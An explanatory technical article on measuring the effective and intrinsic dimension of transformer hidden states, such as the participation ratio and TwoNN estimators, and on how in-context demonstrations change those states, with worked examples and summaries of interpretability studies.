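# Effective Dimension of Transformer Hidden States and In-Context Learning

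## Hidden states, low-rank projection and in-context learning

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, represents each piece of the text it processes as a vector, which is a list of numbers (2,048 in the small model Llama 3.2-1B, and more in larger models). The vectors for one task vary mostly along a few directions, and their effective dimension is roughly the number of those directions. In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers connect effective dimension and in-context learning by studying how the examples affect the vectors.

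A model can sensibly continue the prompt "Donald Trump, label:" with either "President" or "Male". Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*. A few earlier lines in the same format, each with a name followed by "Male" or "Female", would make "Male" the expected answer. The model computes its next word from a single vector, the one at the final colon, so the added lines must change that vector. They might remove information about the presidency, strengthen the information about sex that the vector already holds without removing the presidency, or add information that the query on its own never produced.

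### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table gives each token a starting vector with d coordinates, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions and applies its own matrices to the result. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately.

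Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so after ℓ layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, the vector is a plain sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(0) is the embedding, a(k) is the total output of the attention heads in layer k, and m(k) is the output of that layer's feed-forward block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It notes that content added to the stream stays there until a later layer deletes it. It also notes that the individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The research below therefore deals with directions and rarely with individual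 coordinates, although *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) notes that the coordinates do have a slight special status in practice.

The sum leaves out normalisation, which a modern transformer applies to the vector before each block and again before the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm centres the coordinates and scales the vector to a fixed length, while RMSNorm, used in the Llama models, only scales it. For any single input, normalisation is close to multiplying by a constant, and most analyses ignore it.

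A hidden state is the vector for one token after a given layer. The last token's hidden state matters most because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can draw on the entire prompt. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden states at several tokens with the output of a separate sentence-embedding model. The state at the colon before the label matched the preceding text best, better than the state at the label token itself.

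### From a state to a word

Each token t in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector u(t), and the dot product of u(t) with the final, normalised hidden state h is the token's score, or logit. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the choice between two labels only the gap between their scores counts:

u(President)·h − u(Male)·h = (u(President) − u(Male))·h

The vector in brackets on the right is the label direction. Since h is a sum, the gap is also a sum when the normalising factor is held fixed, so we can measure how much each head and each feed-forward block shifts the gap towards one label or the other.

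A researcher can also apply the same dot products to a state halfway up the network. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, the middle layers often had a decent candidate, and the later layers refined it. For instance, after "model with 175" in a passage about GPT-3, the guess at intermediate layers was "million". The post also explains that the method is not guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same function, yet give gibberish under the lens. Adding small updates to a running sum makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

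The logit lens fails in some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) got nothing interpretable from it before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and did much better by training a linear correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, a newer variant described by Barez and colleagues, multiplies a hidden state by the average derivative of the final state with respect to that hidden state. The result reflects what later layers tend to do with the state, whereas the older lenses mostly estimate the next token.

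The plain logit lens is weaker evidence on the question about demonstrations than it looks. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. If the lens shows "President" falling and "Male" rising from layer to layer, the cause could be either subtracting the presidency or adding maleness.

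### Principal directions and the projector

Studying a task requires hidden states from many prompts. Let H be the n-by-d matrix whose rows are the last-token states of n prompts at one layer. Subtracting the mean state from every row gives the centred matrix X. The covariance matrix C = XᵀX/n (some authors divide by n − 1) measures how the states spread in every direction.

Singular value decomposition finds the directions of greatest spread. It factors the centred matrix as

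X = AΣUᵀ

where the columns of A and of U are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is diagonal, with the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … along it. (Many texts swap the letters.) The columns of U are the principal directions. The variance of the states along direction i is σᵢ²/n, which is also the i-th eigenvalue of C. Effective dimension condenses this list of eigenvalues into one number.

From here on, U denotes the d-by-k matrix containing only the first k columns of the original U. The projector onto these k directions is P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by Uᵀ gives its components along the k directions, and multiplying the result by U rebuilds a d-dimensional vector from those components, which removes anything perpendicular to the k directions. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P. The complementary matrix I − P removes the components along the k directions and keeps the rest.

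A three-dimensional example is enough to show this. Four prompts have the states in the table below, with mean (1, 1, 0). The label direction is (0, 0, 1), so the sign of the third coordinate determines the answer.

| Prompt | State | Centred state | Projected on the first direction | Label score before | Label score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 5, 1) | (3, 4, 1) | (3, 4, 0) | 1 | 0 |
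| B | (4, 5, −1) | (3, 4, −1) | (3, 4, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| C | (−2, −3, 1) | (−3, −4, 1) | (−3, −4, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| D | (−2, −3, −1) | (−3, −4, −1) | (−3, −4, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The singular values of the centred matrix are 10, 2 and 0, so the variances are 25, 1 and 0. The first principal direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and its projector is

P = [0.36, 0.48, 0; 0.48, 0.64, 0; 0, 0, 0]

with semicolons between the rows. For prompt A the first coordinate of the projection is 0.36 × 3 + 0.48 × 4 = 3, the second is 0.48 × 3 + 0.64 × 4 = 4, and the third is 0.

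This projection keeps 25/26 of the variance, about 96%, but loses all four answers. Adding the mean back doesn't restore them, because the mean's third coordinate is zero. Keeping only the second principal direction, (0, 0, 1), would have discarded 96% of the variance and preserved every answer. The eigenvalues alone therefore don't show which directions matter for the answers. The example also illustrates the filtering idea. If the high-variance direction raised the score of an unwanted third word, removing that direction would improve the model's output.

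Not every low-rank map is a projector in this strict sense. Some researchers, including Cho, Yang and colleagues, train a d-by-k matrix followed by a k-by-d one and insert the pair into the network. The pair passes on at most k components of the state, but it can also rotate and rescale them, so the output can point in directions where the input had no component.

### In-context learning and its known parts

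An in-context learning prompt consists of demonstrations, which are inputs paired with their labels, followed by a query, which is the input the model should label. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, and performance on it is the usual baseline. Cho, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.2-1B on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and measured an accuracy of 4.5% zero-shot and 87.4% with eight demonstrations. The averages over six classification datasets were 1.0% and 71.0%.

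The 4.5% baseline shows very little about whether the hidden state distinguishes good reviews from bad ones. The researchers let the model choose any token in its vocabulary and counted only an exact match with the right label, so "good" in place of "positive" was scored as a failure. Guessing randomly between the two labels would have scored about 50%, so a score of 4.5% shows that the model mostly wasn't answering in the expected terms.

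The best-known explanation of how demonstrations help relies on two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about the preceding token into the current token's state. An induction head uses this information when token A appears a second time. It finds the token that followed A the first time and raises that token's score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes this as continuing the sequence A B … A with B. The head can also match similar text rather than identical tokens, in which case it effectively finds the demonstration most like the query and copies its label. This mechanism cannot copy a label that no demonstration contains. Accuracy drops sharply in such cases but usually stays above the zero-shot level, so something else must contribute.

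A task vector is a hidden state, or a sum of head outputs, that induces a task when inserted into a different run of the model. The head-output version is also called a function vector. In an example from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), a function vector extracted from prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow" makes the model answer "bad" when added to the residual stream of the bare prompt "good:". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that the vector from a prompt with several demonstrations is close to a weighted sum of the vectors from the individual demonstrations.

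Adding a task vector to the query's hidden state can be enough to switch the task. The addition could work by removing existing content as well as by supplying new content, because the vector may have negative components that cancel part of the original state.

### Filtering, amplification and writing in

Let h₀ be the hidden state of the query's last token at a given layer in the zero-shot prompt, and let h₁ be the same token's state at that layer when demonstrations precede the query. The difference h₁ − h₀ is the total effect of the demonstrations on that state.

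Filtering means this difference opposes components of h₀ that are irrelevant to the task, so the state retains less information about Trump's presidency. Amplification means it points along relevant components that h₀ already has, so it strengthens the information that Trump is male, which h₀ got from the name alone. Writing in means it adds content from the demonstrations that h₀ lacked, such as the label words.

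Cho, Yang and colleagues argue for filtering, and explicitly against the idea that demonstrations mainly copy new information to the output. Cho, Kato and colleagues, with the same first author, describe writing in, where the model merges each demonstration's text with its label, finds the merged states most similar to the query, and copies them into the query's state. They also report that demonstrations improve the encoding of the query text itself, which looks more like amplification. The three mechanisms can occur together, and the dispute is over how much each contributes.

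Unlike the other two, filtering has to remove part of the residual stream, but a layer can only add to it. To remove the component of h along a unit direction r, some head or feed-forward block must compute r·h and output −(r·h)r. Similarly, applying the projector P to h means adding −(I − P)h.

Transformers do seem to contain parts that work this way. Elhage and colleagues found hints of this in heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose matrices tend to reverse their input. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) then identified heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. Subtraction does not necessarily help with the task, though. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found heads in three Pythia models that push against the correct label in rule-learning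 prompts. Setting their outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

Normalisation can shrink the irrelevant component of a hidden state even when no head subtracts from it. Suppose a state has an irrelevant component of 12 and a relevant one of 5, so its length is 13. If later heads raise the relevant component to 35, the length becomes 37, and the irrelevant component after rescaling to length 1 falls from 0.92 to 0.32. The next block receives only the rescaled vector, so for that block amplifying the relevant component has much the same effect as filtering out the irrelevant one. To tell the two apart, one has to measure the components before rescaling.

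## What effective dimension measures

Each principal direction of a set of hidden states has a variance, which is an eigenvalue λᵢ of the covariance matrix. The effective dimension is the participation ratio (PR) of these eigenvalues:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Suppose k directions have the same variance c and the rest have none. The numerator is then (kc)² and the denominator is kc², so the effective dimension is k. It is d when the states vary equally in all d directions, and 1 when they vary along a single line. An uneven spectrum gives a value in between, usually not a whole number. Del Giudice (2020) describes this kind of measure as an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. Rotating the states, or multiplying them all by the same nonzero constant, doesn't change their effective dimension.

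The formula is easier to interpret when written as PR = 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total variance. If we draw two directions independently, picking direction i with probability pᵢ each time, Σpᵢ² is the probability that both draws give the same direction. If ten directions each have a tenth of the variance, this probability is 1/10 and PR is 10.

In physics, the shares describe how much of a wave sits at each site of a material. The ratio is close to 1 for a wave trapped near one site and equals N for a wave spread evenly over N sites. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) mentions this use for Anderson localization, the trapping of waves in a disordered medium. Neuroscientists apply the same formula to the covariance of neural activity. *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009) calls the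 result N_eff and reports that, for chaotic activity in simulated networks of 1,000 and 2,000 neurons, it grows roughly in proportion to network size. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, compute it for the last-token states of in-context learning prompts.

### Rank, thresholds and entropy

The algebraic rank of the covariance matrix is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. It is nearly useless for real hidden states because it counts a direction with tiny variance the same as one with large variance. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that adding a tiny eigenvalue ε to D equal eigenvalues raises the rank to D + 1 but changes the participation ratio only by order ε. The ratio never exceeds the rank. They also cite a rule of thumb from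 neuroscience that if the ratio is 10, the ten highest-variance directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

Another common method is to count the principal components needed to explain a chosen fraction of the variance, such as 95%. The count depends on the cutoff. With eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, one component explains 80%, two explain 90%, and any higher cutoff requires all three.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, use the Shannon entropy of the shares instead:

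entropy rank = exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ)

The entropy rank was designed as a version of rank that standard numerical methods could minimise, which is impractical for the algebraic rank because it is a whole number that changes in jumps. The entropy rank is at least 1 and at most the algebraic rank, and it equals the algebraic rank only when all the nonzero values are equal. In coding theory, it is roughly the average number of coefficients per random vector that one must keep to approximate long products of such vectors with vanishing error.

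The first component's share of the variance, p₁, is the crudest of these summaries, but it limits the participation ratio to between 1/p₁ and 1/p₁². If the first component has half the variance, the ratio must be between 2 and 4, however the other half is spread across the thousands of remaining directions.

The table gives worked calculations for two invented spectra. One has eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1. In the other, one direction holds half the variance and 4,095 directions share the rest equally.

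| Measure | Formula | Eigenvalues 8, 1, 1 | Half in one direction, half over 4,095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | number of λᵢ above 0 | 3 | 4,096 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | – | 3 | 3,687 |
| Ratio applied to singular values | (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ² | 2.33 | 2,112 |
| Entropy rank of the covariance matrix | exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ) | 1.89 | 128 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 1.52 | 4.00 |
| Inverse of the first share | 1/p₁ | 1.25 | 2 |

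All of these measures except the threshold count belong to the family (Σpᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), which gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues as q grows. The rank is the case q = 0, the entropy rank is the limit as q approaches 1, the participation ratio is q = 2, and 1/p₁ is the limit for very large q. The value never increases as q grows, so no measure in this list can exceed the one before it. The states with the second spectrum can correctly be described as having about 4 dimensions or about 128, depending on the measure.

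The third row can cause confusion because some papers write the participation ratio with singular values σᵢ in place of eigenvalues. The variance along a direction is proportional to σᵢ², so using unsquared singular values amounts to setting q = 1/2, which gives much more weight to the small directions. Yang and colleagues use the standard squared form, (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) uses (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ² for a matrix of regression weights. This is a valid measure of the matrix, but its value isn't comparable with a participation ratio of state variances. The entropy rank has the same ambiguity, because Roy and Vetterli define it on the singular values of any given matrix. For the 8, 1, 1 example, it is 1.89 on the covariance matrix and 2.63 on the centred data matrix.

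### Intrinsic dimension from near neighbours

Points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance in two directions, so the rank, the entropy rank and the participation ratio are all 2. But a single number, the angle, is enough to locate any point. Intrinsic dimension counts these local degrees of freedom, so it is 1 for a circle. The gap can be much larger, as with the curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t), which has equal variance in 100 directions but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

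The usual estimators rely on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows as r^d. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, turned this into the TwoNN estimator, which needs only two distances per point: r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. Let μ = r₂/r₁. If the density of points is roughly constant nearby, the volume inside r₁ and the volume between r₁ and r₂ are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The second volume divided by the first is μ^d − 1, and the unknown density cancels out. The fraction of points with a ratio below μ is then

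F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d), so d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ

One sorts the N ratios, assigns the i-th smallest the value F = i/N, and plots −log(1 − F) against log μ. The slope of the best-fitting line through the origin is the estimate of d. On 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, Facco and colleagues got 2.01. They drop the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme values can ruin the fit. For a heavy-tailed dataset in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%.

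*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a one-line version, d = log 2/log μ, where μ is the median ratio, at which F = 1/2. This ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.007 in 100 dimensions. High dimensions are difficult to estimate because the ratio is so close to 1 that small errors in the distances change d a great deal.

The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, uses k neighbours instead of two. For a point x whose j-th nearest neighbour is at distance rⱼ(x), the local estimate is

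d(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log( r_k(x) / rⱼ(x) ) ]⁻¹, with the sum over j = 1, …, k−1

and the final figure is the average over all points. More neighbours make the estimate steadier, but the surface must then be nearly flat and evenly filled over a larger region. The two methods are close relatives. Applying maximum likelihood to the TwoNN distribution gives d = N/Σ log μᵢ, with no line to fit.

*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) applies TwoNN to last-token hidden states. It uses 5,000 prompts per dataset to keep the estimate stable, and checks the estimate against the maximum-likelihood estimator.

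Even slight noise can inflate near-neighbour estimates of dimension. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added very slight noise in 20 directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the right answer, 2. In larger samples the neighbours were closer together, and the estimate rose once the distances between them were comparable to the noise. They therefore recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a plateau. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to ratios of distances to farther neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and shows how the dimension depends on scale.

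Linear and near-neighbour measures can move in opposite directions in the same network. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) fed 80,000 images to several vision transformers and measured the outputs of their attention heads. The number of components needed for 99% of the variance kept rising from the early layers to the last, while the TwoNN estimate rose and then fell. They interpret this to mean that the later heads' outputs lie on more curved surfaces.

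### Moving two classes apart

The next example, again a worked calculation, is closer to in-context learning. Take equal numbers of positive and negative queries, and let the states within each class have unit variance in each of 100 directions. If the two classes have the same mean, the participation ratio is 100. Now move the class means 20 units apart along one of those directions. This adds 100 to the variance there, raising it from 1 to 101, and the ratio becomes

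(99 + 101)² / (99 + 101²) = 40,000 / 10,300 ≈ 3.9

The spread within each class is unchanged. Near-neighbour estimates hardly change either, because each state's nearest neighbours belong to its own class. The typical squared distance is 200 between two states of the same class and 600 between states of different classes.

Amplification can lower the effective dimension without removing any content. Here it fell from 100 to 3.9, although the demonstrations removed nothing and the total variance doubled. Filtering can also raise it. In the spectrum with one dominant direction and 4,095 small ones, deleting the dominant direction raises the effective dimension from 4 to 4,095.

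One remedy is to subtract each class's own mean before computing the ratio, which gives 100 both before and after the move. Yang and colleagues instead pool the two classes, so their effective dimension reflects the distance between classes as well as the spread within them. For tasks with more than two labels, they compute it for every pair of classes and average the results.

The pooled ratio also depends on the balance of labels. With nine positive queries for every negative one, the separation between the class means adds a variance of only 36, and the pooled ratio is 12.6 instead of 3.9. The model and the two clusters are the same in both cases, with the class means 20 units apart.

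### Sample size and noise

After centring, n hidden states sum to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions and the participation ratio cannot exceed n − 1. The bias begins well before that limit. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for n inputs and q recorded coordinates:

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/n + 1/q + 1/PR(true)

The rule assumes that the states have similar lengths and that all three numbers are large. The term 1/q matters in neuroscience because an electrode array records only some of the neurons. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) simulated a cortical network in which each additional recorded neuron raised the estimated dimension by about 0.36 during spontaneous activity and 0.12 during a stimulus. We can read every coordinate of a language model's hidden states, so only the number of prompts matters. A true dimension of 100 is estimated as about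 50 with 100 prompts and about 91 with 1,000.

The sum Σλᵢ² equals the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all pairs of centred states, including each state paired with itself. These self-pairs are always large, so they inflate the denominator and cause the bias. Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over distinct states in both the numerator and the denominator.

The corrected estimate was tested on a Llama 3 base model, using the last-token states of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary ratio was much too low at every layer, although its overall pattern across layers stayed the same. The corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers.

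Using the same number of prompts in every condition helps, but the estimates still understate the differences between conditions. With 100 prompts, true values of 50 and 200 are estimated as about 33 and 67, so a fourfold difference looks twofold.

Noise, by contrast, raises the ratio. If the real variation fills 10 directions with unit variance in each, and noise adds a variance of 0.01 in each of 4,096 directions, the ratio rises from 10 to about 245 because the tiny variances add up. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for states averaged over a limited number of contexts. The size of the noise varied by a factor of 700 between the models it compares, so noise alone could produce a difference in the ratio. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the ratio from the covariance between them, where independent noise cancels on average.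 Chun and colleagues use a similar correction with two repeated measurements.

A transformer normally gives the same hidden state for the same prompt, but drawing random demonstrations for each query adds variance that acts as measurement noise. Running every query with two independent sets of demonstrations would allow the same correction.

### Centring, outliers and the choice of prompts

Without centring, the mean state acts as one more direction of variation. If the states have unit variance in 100 directions and their mean has length 30, the uncentred ratio is 1.2 instead of 100. Centring fixes this, but it also removes any shift shared by all the states. If demonstrations add the same vector to every query's state, the centred states and the effective dimension at that layer don't change. A task vector that switches the model to a new task could work this way, so a constant effective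 dimension is not evidence that the demonstrations had no effect.

A single coordinate with very large values can dominate the covariance matrix, as happens in some language models. The spectrum with half its variance in one direction has a ratio of only about 4, despite its other 4,095 directions. An unusual prompt can have a similar effect. If 1,000 states have unit variance in each of 100 directions, their typical length is 10 and the ratio is 100. Moving one state 100 units along one of those directions adds about 10 to the variance in that direction and cuts the ratio to 55.

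A sensible check is to remove the largest directions and see whether the conclusion holds. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports such a check for one of its results on small transformers. Rescaling each state to a common length before computing the ratio also limits the influence of long states, and is closer to what the next block receives after normalisation. However, the rescaled ratio measures something slightly different from the ratio for the raw residual stream.

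A participation ratio describes a model on a particular set of prompts, because the prompts determine what varies. If they are all film reviews in one template, for example, none of the variance comes from topic or format, as some would if news headlines were mixed in. Comparing zero-shot and few-shot values therefore makes sense only for the same queries in the same template.

### A transformer trained on a known process

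For a real language model, nobody knows the correct dimension in advance. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied a case where theory supplies it. They trained one-layer transformers, with 64 coordinates per hidden state, on sequences from a three-state hidden Markov process. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays put. It then emits one of three tokens, and the current state's most likely token has probability α.

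The best possible predictor needs only the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. These three probabilities, together called a belief, start at 1/3 each. After every token, the predictor multiplies them by that token's matrix and rescales them to sum to 1. Because they sum to 1, any two of them determine the third, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle. The process is symmetric across its three states, so over all possible sequences the beliefs vary equally along two perpendicular directions in the triangle, and their participation ratio is exactly 2.

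Attention processes earlier tokens in parallel, so it cannot carry out this update one step at a time. The trained models instead add a correction for each earlier token, whose weight is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back. When x is above 1/3, this factor is negative, and the model needs a second head because attention weights cannot be negative. The feed-forward block then bends the result into nearly the right shape, and the principal components of the final states closely match the theoretical triangle.

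Piotrowski and colleagues list the variance shares of the leading components for four settings. The participation ratios in the table are calculated from those shares.

| x | α | Ratio after attention | Ratio at the end | First component's share at the end | Components for 95% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 96% | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 49% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 46% | 6 |
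| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 65% | 3 |

The ratios are all far below 64, so the measure correctly shows that these states vary in only a few directions, but it isn't accurate enough to recover the 2. The final values range from 1.1 to 3.3, and the 2.1 is close to 2 partly by luck, because a third component holds 11% of the variance in that setting.

Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that the oscillating updates may explain the higher dimension at x = 0.5, but they leave the question open. Position in the sequence could also add variance, because every state includes a learned position embedding. This added variance could also account for the value of 1.1. At α = 0.2 the tokens carry little information about the hidden state (at α = 1/3 they would carry none), so the beliefs barely move and any other variation can easily be larger than theirs.

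Near-neighbour estimates would also be hard to interpret here. The beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, so an intrinsic dimension below 2 could be correct.

### Variance and task-relevant information

The participation ratio depends only on variances, so it cannot show which directions matter for the answers. In the previous section's four-prompt example, the ratio is 1.08, but the direction with nearly all the variance has no effect on the answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that a low effective dimension may mean the states concentrate along the label directions and are easier to separate. That may be true in a given model, but the ratio can't establish it, and Yang and colleagues use other measures for separability and alignment.

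A model's final choice between two labels depends on a single direction in its hidden states, regardless of whether their effective dimension is 5 or 500. *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* (Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) defines task-relevant dimension as the size of the smallest state that preserves the information needed for a specified prediction. In the paper's example, predicting a moving body's future position requires different variables than recording its shape.

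Estimating the task-relevant dimension involves training two networks, one to compress the input into k numbers and the other to compress the quantity to predict into k numbers, then measuring how much information the two compressed versions share. The dimension is the smallest k beyond which the shared information stops growing. In one test, four shared variables were hidden in observations with 500 coordinates, and the method estimated four dimensions both with and without added noise. Under noise, the estimates from TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator drifted towards the number of coordinates.

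A trained language model can also lose effective dimensions without an obvious loss of ability. Oskin trained 12-layer models with extra pressure on every layer's state to point towards the final prediction. In the layers before the prediction settles, the participation ratio fell from about 25 to 14. Performance stayed within the normal range on next-word prediction and two language benchmarks, LAMBADA and BLiMP. Oskin treats the fall as a drawback that these tests miss. But the lost dimensions may have held little useful information, and the participation ratio alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

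## How dimension changes across the layers of a language model

The dimension of a model's hidden states changes from layer to layer even when the prompt contains no demonstrations. In most of the studies below, it rises in the early or middle layers and falls later. A fall in the later layers therefore isn't by itself evidence that demonstrations filter out irrelevant directions. This pattern also depends on the measure and the prompts. In one set of small models, the participation ratio dips in the middle layers and is highest at the last layer.

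### Early peaks in protein and image models

Researchers had already seen intrinsic dimension rise and fall across the layers of convolutional networks, an older design for classifying images. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied the TwoNN estimator to two families of transformers, ESM-2 and Image GPT. ESM-2 fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT generates an image one colour token at a time. They averaged the states of all the tokens in a sequence, so each protein or image became a single point.

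In the largest ESM-2 model, the dimension rose to about 32 in the first third of the network, dropped to a long plateau between 5 and 7, and then rose almost to its starting value. Smaller versions peaked at about 20 and 25 but had the same plateau. In the Image GPT models, the dimension peaked between 25 and 32, then fell to about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the network. The two larger models then had a second, lower peak. Before training, the dimension was about the same across Image GPT's layers. In both families, the early peak appeared first during training, and the low-dimensional layers after it developed later.

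Images of the same class, and proteins with a distant common ancestor, were most often near neighbours in the layers just after the peak. Valeriani and colleagues propose that the models expand the data into many dimensions, compress it into a few that represent its meaning, and then decode it into the details needed for the output. They attribute the final rise in dimension in the protein models to the training task of recovering missing parts of the input.

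### The peak in language models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models (OPT, Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per state. They took the last-token states of 20-word passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts, in samples of 10,000. They estimated the dimension of these states with GRIDE, Denti and colleagues' extension of TwoNN.

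The estimated dimensions were on the order of 10. In four of the five models, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, it was high from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the final layer, which was smaller than the first in every model except OLMo.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the words of each collection before cutting it into passages. This kept the word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning, and the dimension stayed low at every layer. Shuffled passages are more varied than real ones as sequences of words, so variety in the input alone doesn't explain the peak. A second control used saved copies of Pythia from different points in its training. The untrained model had no peak, and the peak grew and sharpened during training.

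Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the states at the peak still reflect the original words. They found each passage's nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how that neighbour ranked by distance at another. Neighbours at the peak predicted neighbours at the first layer poorly, so the model had regrouped the passages by the time it reached the peak. Peak layers in different models predicted each other's neighbours well. Small classifiers trained on the states began to do reasonably well around the peak at recognising grammatical and semantic properties and at judging sentiment and toxicity.

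The researchers conclude that the model first forms an abstract representation of the text during the peak. Valeriani and colleagues had concluded that the richest representation is in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. These claims are partly compatible, because information can first become available at the peak and then become easier to use in later layers. The two studies also used different kinds of model and different hidden states, so neither refutes the other.

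### Recent measurements on text and task prompts

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are also low in other language models. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) studied six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found an intrinsic dimension of 1–3% of the width, or about 8 to 23 dimensions for a model with 768 coordinates per state.

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave 28 models multiple-choice questions instead of ordinary text and measured dimension at the last token with three near-neighbour estimators. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, although the models' hidden states have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The rise and fall in dimension across layers was clearest in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. The dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly and tended to move in one direction.

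A block whose output varies along only one direction adds very little to the dimension of the residual stream, but it doesn't remove the directions already there. So the hump in the feed-forward outputs is not evidence that the hidden states themselves lose dimensions.

Joshi and colleagues also applied the logit lens at each layer to see when the correct answer became readable. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, accuracy rose as dimension fell from a sharp peak. On science and mathematics exam questions, the dimension profile was flatter, though the largest jumps in accuracy still followed the peak. In Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy instead began to rise after the residual stream's dimension reached a low point. The researchers call the link between dimension and decisions correlational.

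Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a later peak in their mixture-of-experts models, described in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*. A mixture-of-experts model divides each feed-forward block into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. They trained models with 3.4 billion and 8 billion parameters and applied TwoNN to the states entering each block. The dimension rose through the shallow layers, peaked in the middle-to-deep layers and declined gradually near the output, though the last block's inputs still had a higher dimension than those of any block in the shallow group. The same ordering was visible early in training.

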